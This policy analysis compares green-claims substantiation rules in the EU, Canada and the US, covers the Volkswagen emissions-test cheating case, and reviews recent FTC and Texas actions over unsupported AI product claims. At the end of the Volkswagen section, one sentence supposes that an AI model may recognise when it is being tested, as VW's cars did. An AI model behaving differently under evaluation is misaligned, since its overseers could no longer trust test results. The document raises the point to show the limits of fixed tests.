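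The company would have to review its evidence at least every five years, and sooner if it changed its plastic supplier or anything else happened that might make the claim inaccurate. An updated claim would need fresh verification. National authorities would check claims on the market and give a company that broke the rules 30 days to correct or drop its claim. Penalties would include fines large enough to remove the profit, confiscation of revenue from the product, and exclusion from public contracts and funding for up to a year. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover, as under the 2005 directive.

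### The price of the evidence and the missing price of the check

The Commission estimated what companies would spend on evidence for several kinds of claim.

| Claim | Estimated cost of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A simple fact about materials, such as recycled content | €500 |
| The environmental footprint of one product, if the EU method has rules for that product category | €4,000 |
| The environmental footprint of one product without such rules | €8,000 |
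| The environmental footprint of a whole company in a sector without such rules | €54,000 |

The shampoo company would be in the first row, but €500 looks too low. The Commission assumed that the company could prove the claim from documents it already had about its materials. Those documents might establish the 70% figure, but the assessment also had to address how the bottle compared with others and whether the recycled plastic caused harm elsewhere, and the documents would not show either.

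An €8,000 footprint claim would cost a company less than one cent per bottle if it sold a million bottles, and 80 cents if it sold ten thousand. The Commission recognised that the burden would be heavier for small companies, and it exempted microenterprises (fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover) unless they wanted a certificate. Larger companies could control their costs by choosing a narrower claim or making none.

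None of these figures includes the verifier's fee. The Commission asked legislators to approve verification, the most novel part of the system, without an estimate of its total cost. It said it could not credibly estimate this because the total would depend on how many claims companies made and how broad those claims were. It had added verification while preparing the proposal, to supplement the options it had chosen in its impact assessment.

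### How the negotiations broke down

Verification was popular at first. Members of the public preferred this option in the Commission's 2020 consultation, and some business associations also suggested it. Consumer groups said companies could also rely on existing tools, such as established ecolabels. The European Environmental Bureau "strongly welcomes" the proposal in its position paper (EEB, 2023). On 12 March 2024, Parliament adopted its position by 467 votes to 65, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

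Both legislators wanted to make verification easier for simple claims. Parliament asked the Commission to create a simplified system within 18 months of the law taking effect. According to Parltrack, this system could include a presumption that certain claims complied. In June 2024 the Council, which represents national governments, went further and proposed that some less complex claims should need neither a verifier nor a full assessment. One example was a claim that a product exceeded the minimum requirements of another EU law.

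The governments' version also applied the law to microenterprises, which the Commission had wanted to exempt. The exemption was still in dispute when negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission met in January and April 2025. They had scheduled a third meeting for 23 June.

In the week before that meeting, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025) quotes the EPP's complaint about "overly complex" procedures. Two groups to the EPP's right sent similar letters, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces that it intends to withdraw its proposal*. On Friday 20 June, a Commission spokesman announced that the Commission intended to withdraw the proposal. Fortuna (2025), in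 *Commission moves to withdraw greenwashing proposal in another blow to Green Deal*, called the decision a surprise, since the law was close to final approval.

The Commission's concern about microenterprises does not fully explain the collapse. Sandro Gozi, one of Parliament's two negotiators, said he did not understand the withdrawal because Parliament agreed with the exemption, Fashion Dive reports. He also accused the Commission of "taking instructions", according to Pioneers Post's *EU anti-greenwashing law torpedoed after Commission's shock U-turn* (2025). If microenterprises had been the only obstacle, governments could have accepted the exemption and finished the law. But Italy withdrew its support, which gave opponents a blocking minority, enough governments to prevent the Council from agreeing, according to CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive*. The third meeting did not take place.

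The environmental groups ECOS, ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau condemned the Commission's decision. ECOS said policymakers should find a solution and unblock the law. An industry statement in Just Drinks called instead for "a simpler, more consistent framework" that would still let companies communicate about sustainability.

### Pending, then listed for withdrawal

The announcement did not legally end the proposal, because a withdrawal needs the approval of the College of Commissioners (the Commission's members acting together). The Commission President later said there had never been an intention to withdraw it. EESC's *Withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive*, a newsletter article from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, gives 20 June 2025 as the date of withdrawal. In October 2025 the Commission still listed the proposal as pending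 in its plans for 2026.

That changed on 4 November 2026, when the European Commission proposed in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) to withdraw initiatives that had "failed to secure sufficient support" in Parliament and the Council. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counts 18 of them. The next day, a statement from the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKÖ, 2026) named the Green Claims Directive as one and welcomed its removal. The Commission's wording leaves a last formal step, but nothing suggests that the directive will return in its present form.

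Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, slightly overstates the problem in saying that the surviving rules leave companies with "no clear way" of proving their claims. A company can still defend a specific claim with good evidence, and an authority or court will decide whether that evidence is sufficient. But companies lack a common standard that would let them know the decision in advance.

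### Canada's proof-of-testing rule

Canada already required companies to test claims about a product's performance before making them, and a company could break this rule even if its claim was true. In *Chatr Wireless* (2013), an Ontario court found that the phone company Rogers had not misled customers by advertising fewer dropped calls than its new rivals, but had broken the law in some cities by failing to test the claim first.

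Bill C-59, which the government introduced in November 2023, extended this approach to the environment. Its greenwashing provisions became part of the Competition Act on 20 June 2024, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *2025 budget proposes amending Competition Act greenwashing provisions* recounts. A company that advertised a product's environmental benefits needed an "adequate and proper test". If it advertised the benefits of its business or activities, such as a plan to reach net zero, it needed "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". In both cases, the company had to prove that it had met the standard, whereas in the United States the FTC must prove that an advertiser lacked a reasonable basis.

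A corporation could have to pay a penalty of C$10 million (C$15 million for a repeat violation) or three times the benefit it gained from the claim, whichever was greater. If the benefit could not reasonably be calculated, 3% of the corporation's worldwide annual revenue replaced the tripled amount. A company that had exercised due diligence could avoid a financial penalty.

From 20 June 2025, private parties, including environmental groups, could also ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring a case if the case was in the public interest. Before then, they depended on the Competition Bureau, the government's enforcer, to act on their complaints.

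Some companies responded before anyone had enforced the new rules. In June 2024 the Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed the content from its website and blamed uncertainty about the law. Canada's Competition Bureau was already investigating one of the group's advertising campaigns.

The phrase "internationally recognized methodology" caused the most trouble because the Act did not define it. According to MLT Aikins' *Proposed legislation would scale back "anti-greenwashing" provisions in Competition Act*, the Bureau gave little substantive guidance in the first six to twelve months, which led to significant confusion. The Bureau eventually said it would probably accept a method recognized in at least two countries. This guidance helped but did not bind the Tribunal, where private parties would soon be able to bring their own cases.

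In its budget of 4 November 2025, the government said that the provisions had "created investment uncertainty" and had in some cases "slowed or reversed efforts to protect the environment". It promised to remove the methodology requirement and the right of third parties to bring greenwashing cases. BD&P's *Budget 2025* points out that Bill C-15, introduced the same day, was much narrower than the budget's description. The bill became law on 26 March 2026, according to MLT Aikins' *Federal government narrows scope of the Competition Act's anti-greenwashing provisions*.

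| Rule | Before 26 March 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental claims about a product | Adequate and proper test | Unchanged |
| Environmental claims about a business or its activities | Adequate and proper substantiation under an internationally recognized methodology | Adequate and proper substantiation |
| Burden of proof | On the company | Unchanged |
| Private cases, with the Tribunal's permission | From June 2025, over both kinds of claim | Not over environmental claims about a business or its activities |

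Under the change to private cases described in Mondaq's *Proposed legislation would scale back anti greenwashing provisions in Competition Act*, an environmental group can still ask to challenge a "biodegradable" bag, but it must persuade the Bureau to act if it objects to an oil company's net-zero plan.

### Which objections held up

Companies objected to both laws on five grounds, some better supported by evidence than others. Cost was the main complaint in Europe. WKÖ argues that verification fees and life-cycle studies would have been expensive, on top of the work of complying with the 2024 directive. It is right that some claims would have needed a full life-cycle study, but the Commission did not require one for every claim. Since no company paid for verification under the proposed directive, nobody knows whether the fees would have been closer to €200 or €20,000. The Commission could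 have reduced this uncertainty by running a trial with a few verifiers and several hundred real claims.

WKÖ also expected that companies would have to wait for approval. The proposed articles set no deadline for the verifier, so a maker of sunscreen or Christmas decorations could have missed its selling season. Canada's law avoided this problem because companies could publish a claim as soon as they had their evidence. Canadian companies still objected strongly to the law, which suggests that removing prior verification from the European proposal would not have satisfied all its critics.

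The objection about missing methods was the best supported. The Commission had considered making companies use its own environmental footprint method, but found that it did not cover fish stocks, farm biodiversity or microplastics released from textiles, and that it was unsuitable as the only proof of claims about durability or recyclability. Its proposal therefore let companies choose their methods, within general criteria, and left much of the judgment to verifiers. Canada required a recognised method without checking that one existed for each type of claim, and repealed the requirement after 21 months. Legislators who wanted to require proof of AI safety claims would also have to choose between requiring a recognised method and leaving much of the judgment to companies and verifiers, and they would have fewer established methods to draw on.

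Vagueness was a problem in Canada, but it does not fully explain the repeal. The government kept "adequate and proper," which is also vague. Courts had already ruled on those words in cases about product performance, whereas "internationally recognized methodology" was new. Companies also faced large penalties and possible lawsuits from campaigners. Earlier guidance from the Bureau would have helped clarify the new phrase, but it would not have addressed the penalties or lawsuits.

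Critics warned that both laws would make companies stop talking about the environment. Rainer Trefelik, head of WKÖ's retail division, predicted that companies would drop their claims or that products would disappear from the shelves. Canada's law clearly discouraged some speech, since the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, went silent. But a rule that requires proof should make companies withdraw claims they cannot support, and we cannot tell from an empty website how many of the removed claims were true. To show that the law had suppressed useful information, critics would need examples of companies that had good evidence and still kept quiet. The Pathways Alliance is a poor example because it removed everything at once, including material from a campaign already under investigation.

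## What green-claims rules changed in practice

Some companies respond to green-claims rules by withdrawing their claims, as Canada's oil sands producers did. Others keep advertising but word their claims more precisely, find better evidence or reduce their pollution. A company can do any of these without the others. If a paper towel maker changes "recycled" to "30% recycled", buyers learn more, but the towels contain no more recycled paper than before.

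### US supermarket labels after 1992

The best early evidence on wording comes from an audit of American supermarket labels. Robert Mayer, Jason Gray-Lee and Debra Scammon of the University of Utah and Brenda Cude of the University of Illinois began the audit in September 1992, a few weeks after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the Green Guides. According to the FTC's *Request for Comment Concerning Environmental Marketing Guides* (1995), they examined brands in 16 product categories at supermarkets in five widely separated places every six months until September 1994. They tracked nine kinds of claim, including recycled content, degradability and brand names containing words such as "eco".

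The first round found that few companies were following the Guides, but later rounds found clear improvement in several kinds of claim. Starek (1995) summarised the changes in *The FTC's Environmental Marketing Guides*, a speech he gave as an FTC commissioner. Companies increasingly gave an exact percentage when they advertised recycled content. When they said they had reduced a package, they were more likely to say what they were comparing it with. "Degradable" almost disappeared from products that go to landfills, but remained on products that go down the drain, where it was usually justified.

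"Recyclable" claims improved much less. Two years after the Guides appeared, most companies still used the word without an adequate qualification, and those that did add one chose weaker wording than the FTC had suggested. The reason may have been commercial, since a note saying that few towns could recycle the package would have weakened one of the most attractive claims a company could make. In an industry survey that Starek cites, 44% of consumers named recyclable packaging as their first choice, twice as many as chose less packaging.

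The auditors found substantially more environmental claims in 1994 than in 1992, although the FTC had worried that its advice might discourage truthful advertising. Claims on the fronts of packages increased by more than a third. Starek reports in a later speech, *The Alliance for Beverage Cartons and the Environment Symposium*, that the auditors concluded claims had become more specific and better qualified without becoming less frequent.

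During the 1996 review of the Guides, however, the FTC recorded that a trade association had submitted a survey in which 56% of responding members said the Guides had generally inhibited their environmental claims. Both findings could be accurate, since a company might drop one claim and add two others. But the auditors counted labels, while the association asked for the opinions of members who had an interest in looser rules.

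It is harder to say how much of the change the Guides caused, because the auditors had no comparison group and collected no labels before the Guides appeared. Their first round is a reasonable substitute for those earlier labels, since companies had hardly had time to reprint their packaging. However, 1992 may have been an unusual starting year. Lipske's *Green Seal of Approval* (1994), citing a firm that tracks new products, reports that green claims rose from 4.5% of products in 1989 to 12.6% in 1991. Then, in the first half of 1992, claims on health and beauty products fell. The Tan Sheet's *Environmental Marketing Claims for H&BAs/OTCs Decrease in First Half of 1992* quotes the EPA's suggestion that lawsuits, state rules and the lack of federal guidelines had confused companies. Some of the later increase may therefore have been a recovery.

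The FTC was also bringing many more cases while the auditors worked, so we cannot separate the effect of the written rule from that of enforcement. Sauer and Leffler's study of the substantiation programme has the same limitation. The near-disappearance of "degradable" is still good evidence that the rule and enforcement together can remove a specific misleading claim within about two years.

The auditors could see how a company worded its claim but not whether the claim was true. A "30% recycled" label counted as more specific even if the company had no records to support the figure.

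### How TerraChoice failed almost every product

TerraChoice, a Canadian environmental marketing firm, tried to assess whether claims were supported as well as how they were worded. For *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"* (2007), researchers recorded every environmental claim they saw in six large stores and tested each against a list of faults, or "sins". The firm repeated the exercise in *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009) and *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010). Journalists and campaigners have often quoted the results, which for North America were as follows.

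| Fieldwork | Stores | Products | Claims | Products with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2007 | 6 | 1,018 | 1,753 | 1 (0.1%) |
| November 2008 and January 2009 | 24 | 2,219 | 4,996 | 25 (1.1%) |
| March to May 2010 | 34 | 5,296 | 12,061 | about 230 (4.4%) |

In 2007, TerraChoice classed less than 1% of the claims on these products as false. It classed 57% as "hidden trade-offs", meaning that the company promoted one environmental benefit and ignored other effects that might matter more. Another 26% had "no proof", meaning that the researchers could find no supporting evidence in the store or on the product's website.

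Suppose a box of tissues is truthfully labeled "made with 30% recycled paper" and the manufacturer has the mill's records on file. The claim is specific, and the FTC would probably accept it. TerraChoice could fail it for having no proof, because the manufacturer has not published the records and US law does not require it to. Even if the records were published, TerraChoice could fail the claim as a hidden trade-off because it leaves out the mill's water and energy use. The Utah auditors would have counted the same label as an improvement.

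The scoring also made the failure rate higher for products than for claims, because one faulty claim was enough to fail a product, and the average product in 2010 made more than two claims. If half of all claims were sound and faults were spread randomly, only a quarter of products with two claims would pass.

The surveys did find a problem with vague language. In 2010, 67% of products made at least one claim that TerraChoice considered too vague, such as an unexplained "eco-friendly", even though the Guides had warned against such claims for 18 years. That figure can't be compared with the 11% reported for vagueness in 2007. The 2007 survey reported shares of claims and apparently assigned each claim a single fault, since its categories add up to 100%. The 2010 survey reported shares of products, which could have several faults.

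A change in scoring also makes the apparent progress between 2009 and 2010 hard to interpret. TerraChoice described the rise in faultless products as early evidence of good news, but it had changed how it defined and applied the hidden trade-off category. The share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71% to 27% in a little over a year, and the firm acknowledged that this was at least partly due to the change. Over the same period, the share with no accessible proof rose from 56% to 70%, largely because of claims that toys and baby products were free of the chemical BPA.

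In 2010 TerraChoice had two analysts assess each product independently, and the project's leader settled disagreements. This made the analysts more likely to apply the criteria consistently, but it could not make the criteria a good measure of deception.

TerraChoice also had a financial interest in the results. It sold advice on green marketing, its reports recommended the EcoLogo certification scheme, and by 2010 it belonged to UL, one of the world's largest product certifiers. News & Review's *Behind the label* noted that TerraChoice could benefit if its findings led more manufacturers to seek certification. In 2010 the firm reported that more than 30% of products with a certificate from a leading scheme had no faults, compared with 4.4% of all products. That comparison is partly circular, because the firm counted a reliable certificate as proof, which cleared a product of one of the most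 common faults. Even with that advantage, nearly 70% of the certified products had at least one fault.

In 2010, about 31% of products also carried a label or image that falsely suggested an outside endorsement, up from 23% the year before. TerraChoice bought one such mark online for $15. Demand for independent verification had evidently encouraged some companies to fake it.

TerraChoice's figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many green claims were unlawful. The European Commission's finding that about half of 150 claims were vague, misleading or unfounded is more plausible, though that category is also broad. Neither survey shows that the rules had made green claims reliable, and the watchdog Truth in Advertising still considered greenwashing a pervasive problem in its *Green Guides Review* (2023).

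### Whether companies polluted less

Many companies and campaigners told the FTC in 1995 that the Guides encouraged manufacturers to improve their products, but nobody supported this opinion with measurements of waste or emissions. The idea is reasonable, since a company has more reason to use recycled material if it can advertise it and its rivals cannot falsely make the same claim.

The Guides are difficult to evaluate because they took effect throughout the United States on the same day. Ideally, a study would compare similar companies that were and were not covered by them, before and after they began. Several states adopted the Guides into their own laws at different times, but comparing states does not help much when a manufacturer prints the same package for the whole country.

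Researchers have made such a comparison for a different kind of rule, mandatory emissions disclosure. Since 2013 Britain has required its listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting climate change with disclosure?*, compared these companies with other European firms before and after the change. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

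This is much stronger evidence about conduct than any count of labels, since the researchers used emissions from individual plants in Europe's carbon market. But Britain also began to tax the carbon in power-station fuels in 2013, so the result depends on separating the effects of the two policies. More importantly, a disclosure mandate applies to every company in its scope, while a heavy polluter can comply with a substantiation rule by making no claims, so there is no good reason to expect the same 8% from a rule on advertising.

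Rules on investment fund names are closer to green-claims law, because they govern what a seller may call its product. Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which applied to existing funds from 21 May 2025, require a fund with a word such as "sustainable" in its name to put at least 80% of its money into investments that meet its stated environmental or social aims. The fund must also exclude certain fossil-fuel companies. A fund could comply by selling investments that didn't meet these rules or by dropping the word, and many funds changed their names.

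A more accurate name helps investors, but it does little for the climate if the fund keeps the same shares. Even a fund that sells its oil shares must sell them to somebody else. The guidelines therefore directly improve labelling, but they would reduce emissions only if companies later found it harder or more expensive to raise money.

### Volkswagen and the official test

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as "Clean Diesel". The cars had passed the government's emissions test, which is the kind of evidence a substantiation rule usually encourages. From 2009 to 2015, the company sold or leased more than half a million of them there, many to drivers who wanted a car that polluted less.

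The official test took place in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease.

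Road tests led to the discovery of the fraud, which regulators' routine checks and customer complaints had not exposed. A driver cannot see or smell the difference between legal and illegal levels of nitrogen oxides, so "clean" was a credence claim. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know how diesel cars performed outside the laboratory. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads in California. They also drove one of the Volkswagens to Seattle and back.

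Both Volkswagens met the standard in a California regulator's laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW generally stayed within it. The BMW's result suggested that neither the equipment nor the driving conditions explained the Volkswagens' higher emissions on the road.

The engineers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the cheating software. This was more than a year after the road tests and about six years after the first of these cars went on sale.

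The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Volkswagen over its "Clean Diesel" advertising in March 2016, alongside actions by the EPA, California and private owners. Under the settlements, most owners could sell their car back at its pre-scandal price or have it modified, and they received a cash payment either way. Volkswagen repaid more than $9.5 billion to buyers, according to a headline in the FTC's *Environmentally Friendly Products*. This exceptional recovery depended on a wealthy defendant, an admission of deliberate cheating and several enforcers acting together. The FTC also sued five years before *AMG Capital* restricted its power to obtain refunds.

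Substantiation law covered Volkswagen's conduct. A company has no reasonable basis for a claim if it knows that its test results do not represent normal use, and Firestone had lost a case over an unrepresentative test even though it had not cheated. The law's weakness was in detecting violations, since an FTC lawyer who asked Volkswagen for its evidence in 2012 would have received genuine EPA certificates.

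Passing a predictable test is therefore poor evidence if the product can recognise the test. A second independent laboratory would not have helped if it had followed the same procedure. The engineers succeeded because they changed the conditions, which they could do because anyone may buy or rent a car and drive it. Outsiders would find it harder to do this with an AI model that its developer has not released, and the model may also be able to tell when it is being tested.

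### How often regulators act

The FTC has brought its green cases in bursts. Starek lists 25 settlements over environmental claims between the publication of the Guides in 1992 and May 1996: six in 1993, fourteen in 1994, two in 1995 and three in the first five months of 1996. By December 1995, the FTC and state attorneys general had together brought more than thirty cases.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought few if any cases over environmental marketing claims from 2000 to 2008. It resumed in 2009, and in October 2013 it announced six actions on one day, including the complaint against ECM BioFilms. Another was against AJM Packaging, a maker of paper plates and bags, which had settled a case over "biodegradable" claims in 1994. AJM paid $450,000 for violating the order from that settlement. An old settlement can therefore make a second offence expensive, but only if the agency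 is still monitoring compliance years later.

Even fourteen cases a year is a small number compared with the thousands of products in TerraChoice's surveys, so a company that used a vague claim could reasonably expect the FTC not to notice. The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own complaints body, also applies the Green Guides. It reviews claims that competitors challenge or that it finds itself, and refers companies to the FTC if they do not respond or comply. In January 2022 it decided that a drain cleaner's slogan, "Finally…POWER Meets Green", conveyed a broad environmental benefit that the company could not support (Environmental Law Institute, 2026). The FTC had first warned against such general claims thirty years earlier.

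Britain has tried to make each case quicker and more costly for the company. When the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law there, published its Green Claims Code in 2021, it could not fine a company for misleading consumers. It had to negotiate or persuade a court to order the company to stop. In March 2024, after an investigation of about twenty months, the fashion retailers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda agreed to change their green claims about clothes and paid no penalty.

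Since 6 April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first winning in court. The company can still appeal to a court. The FTC has no comparable general power to fine companies for a first offence.

The CMA first used its new power in November 2025, when it opened eight investigations into hidden fees and high-pressure selling. The consumer group Which? has found that businesses need to be more vigilant about complying with the Green Claims Code, so the CMA has plenty of possible green cases. Larger fines should make companies more careful, but how much will depend on the number of green cases the CMA brings as well as the maximum penalty.

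### Which features worked

The verdicts in this table concern green claims, and most rest on one or two pieces of evidence.

| Feature | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a specific term and enforcing the definition | Worked for some terms | "Degradable" nearly disappeared from US products sent to landfills by 1994, and recycled-content claims became more exact |
| Asking companies to qualify an attractive word | Largely failed for "recyclable" | Most such claims still lacked an adequate qualification two years after the Guides |
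| Advising companies against vague general claims | Failed to remove them | TerraChoice found vague claims on 67% of products in 2010, though it used its own criteria |
| Voluntary certification | Mixed | Certified products had fewer faults in TerraChoice's survey, but the scoring favoured them, and 31% of all products carried a false label |
| A fixed official test | Failed against deliberate cheating | Volkswagen's cars passed in the laboratory and exceeded the limit up to 40 times on the road |
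| Independent tests in normal use | Worked | Engineers with portable equipment found the excess emissions that official tests had missed |
| Refunds for buyers | Worked in one exceptional case | Volkswagen repaid more than $9.5 billion, before *AMG Capital* limited the FTC's powers |
| Minimum standards for a product's name | Changed names; effect on pollution unknown | Many European funds changed their names under the 2025 guidelines |
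| Compulsory disclosure of emissions | Probably reduced emissions | British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to other European firms |
| Prior verification of each claim | Untested | The EU proposal never became law |
| Large fines without a court case | Too new to judge | The CMA gained the power in April 2025 and used it first on pricing |
| Banning listed generic claims outright | Too new to judge | The EU rules have applied only since 27 September 2026 |

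## US enforcement against unsupported claims for AI products, 2023 to 2026

The FTC has applied the reasonable-basis rule to AI products under existing law. In February 2023 its staff published a blog post, *Keep your AI claims in check*, which warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI could do or claim without proof that it outperformed a non-AI product. In September 2024 the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. Three involved a familiar kind of fraud, business opportunities that supposedly used AI to make people money quickly, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). The fifth, against the writing-tool company Rytr, did not depend on claims about the product's performance, and the FTC later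 abandoned it.

Four other cases are more useful comparisons for safety claims, because each concerned a stated level of performance. The FTC brought three, against Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision, and Texas brought the fourth, against Pieces Technologies. All four companies settled, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

### Workado's borrowed accuracy figure

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that predicted whether a person or an AI program had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. Mistakes by such tools can lead a teacher to accuse an honest student of cheating.

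According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado neither built nor tested the model behind its AI-text detector. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and posted it online. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from their results on academic text, although it sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%.

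The FTC's announcement gave the accuracy of Workado's detector on "general-purpose content" as 53%, the figure most often quoted against the company. According to the complaint, however, the model recognised 53.2% of the AI-written texts in the non-academic material, whereas accuracy also counts the human texts it classified correctly. If this detection rate and the overall accuracy figure came from the same test, and half the texts were human, the model must have classified about 96% of the human ones correctly. The agency's comparison to a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether the detector will catch AI text, but a student afraid of a false accusation would still much prefer the detector. On either measure, Workado had no support for its claim of 98.3% accuracy.

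### Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv sold walk-through security scanners to stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the company had advertised its Express scanner as detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, so visitors would not have to empty their pockets. Evolv also said the scanner would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. It insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. The FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" in its complaint, as quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group.

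A more sensitive setting on such a scanner catches more weapons but also stops more people carrying laptops and water bottles. In October 2022 an Express scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, which could mean about 500 needless searches every morning in a school of 1,000 students. Evolv introduced another setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but acknowledged that the scanner would still miss some and that schools might need more staff. A company can mislead buyers by accurately reporting its product's best detection rate and lowest false alarm rate if no single setting achieves both.

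Evolv's marketing relied on a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which the company called "fully independent". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences and disclosed none of this.

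The test took place at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. NBC 5 Chicago reports that Evolv released a favourable 25-page account of it but withheld a 52-page version. The technology firm IPVM obtained the longer version when someone released it by mistake in response to a records request. It showed that the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives. Even the full results would have been weak evidence for schools, where nearly everyone carries a bag full of metal and electronics.

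The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts without paying for the remaining term. It excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they knew what they were getting. A month's trial would have shown them how often the scanner gave false alarms, but not how often it missed a knife, unless someone brought one in and staff found it another way. The scanner's miss rate is therefore close to a credence quality even for an experienced customer.

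After *AMG Capital*, the FTC could not recover past payments through this kind of lawsuit, and the commissioners disagreed about whether it could offer cancellation instead. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented from the cancellation part of the settlement. Ferguson supported cancellation because it affected only future payments, but he thought it was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

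### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

IntelliVision made facial recognition software that people used to access their home security systems, among other uses. From late 2018 to early 2024, its website advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. The company also said that a photograph or video could not fool the software, and told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market.

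Public test results contradicted some of these claims. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests facial recognition programs and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted its software in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 it was not among the 100 best programs at avoiding one common error, failing to recognise that two images show the same person. IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support the claim of zero bias. It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, and reached its claimed "millions" of faces by using technology to make several variants of each image.

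The bias charge raised a question of definition that would also arise for "safe". Some people think an unbiased program must have the same error rate for every group, while others think it is enough that the developer took care to avoid artificial differences. In a second *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) refused to choose a definition. He reasoned that because IntelliVision had not explained what it meant by bias, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. He cited the FTC's policy statements on deception and substantiation.

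This was one commissioner's explanation of his vote, but he became FTC chairman a few weeks later. By his reasoning, the agency could challenge an unqualified claim that an AI product is "safe" without needing a theory of AI safety.

### Pieces and a rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells AI software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Texas thought the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that Pieces might have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The attorney general announced a settlement in September 2024.

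Pieces disputed the attorney general's account. It told Healthcare Dive that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products and that the industry had no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. The company had spent several years building its own system. It selected summaries at random, and a second AI program compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination.

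Random selection helps, but a rate this low is difficult to establish. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The result would also depend on the checking program. If the program missed half of the severe errors, the measured rate would be half the true one, however many summaries the company sampled. Someone must also decide which errors are severe, since leaving out a patient's allergy could be fatal in one case and make no difference in another.

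### Evidence from one setting, claims about all of them

Workado made nearly the same mistake as Firestone, which found that its tire stopped faster on one wet surface and then advertised that result for every road. Workado's result on research abstracts supported a claim only about research abstracts. Evolv used a stadium test to sell scanners to schools. IntelliVision had some tests of its protection against photographs and videos, but they were too limited to support an unqualified claim and did not examine whether the protection worked equally well for different groups. Pieces is a less clear example of this mistake because its measurements themselves were in doubt.

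This mistake is particularly easy to make with AI. A model often performs best on material that resembles its training data, and a developer may not know which differences matter until customers encounter them. Models are also easy to reuse, so a company can sell one for a purpose its developers never considered. Workado's detector was a student project on academic writing before it became a commercial product for marketers.

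In these cases, the FTC had evidence against the companies' claims that it may lack in others. Existing results contradicted claims by Workado and IntelliVision, and Evolv's scanner had failed in a school. The agency alleged that the main performance claims were either false or unsubstantiated, and it could probably have proved several of them false. The clearest exception is IntelliVision's claim that nobody could fool its software with a photograph or video, because the complaint cited only inadequate testing. The cases therefore show that the substantiation rule applies to AI, but they seldom show it covering claims that a rule against false claims could not.

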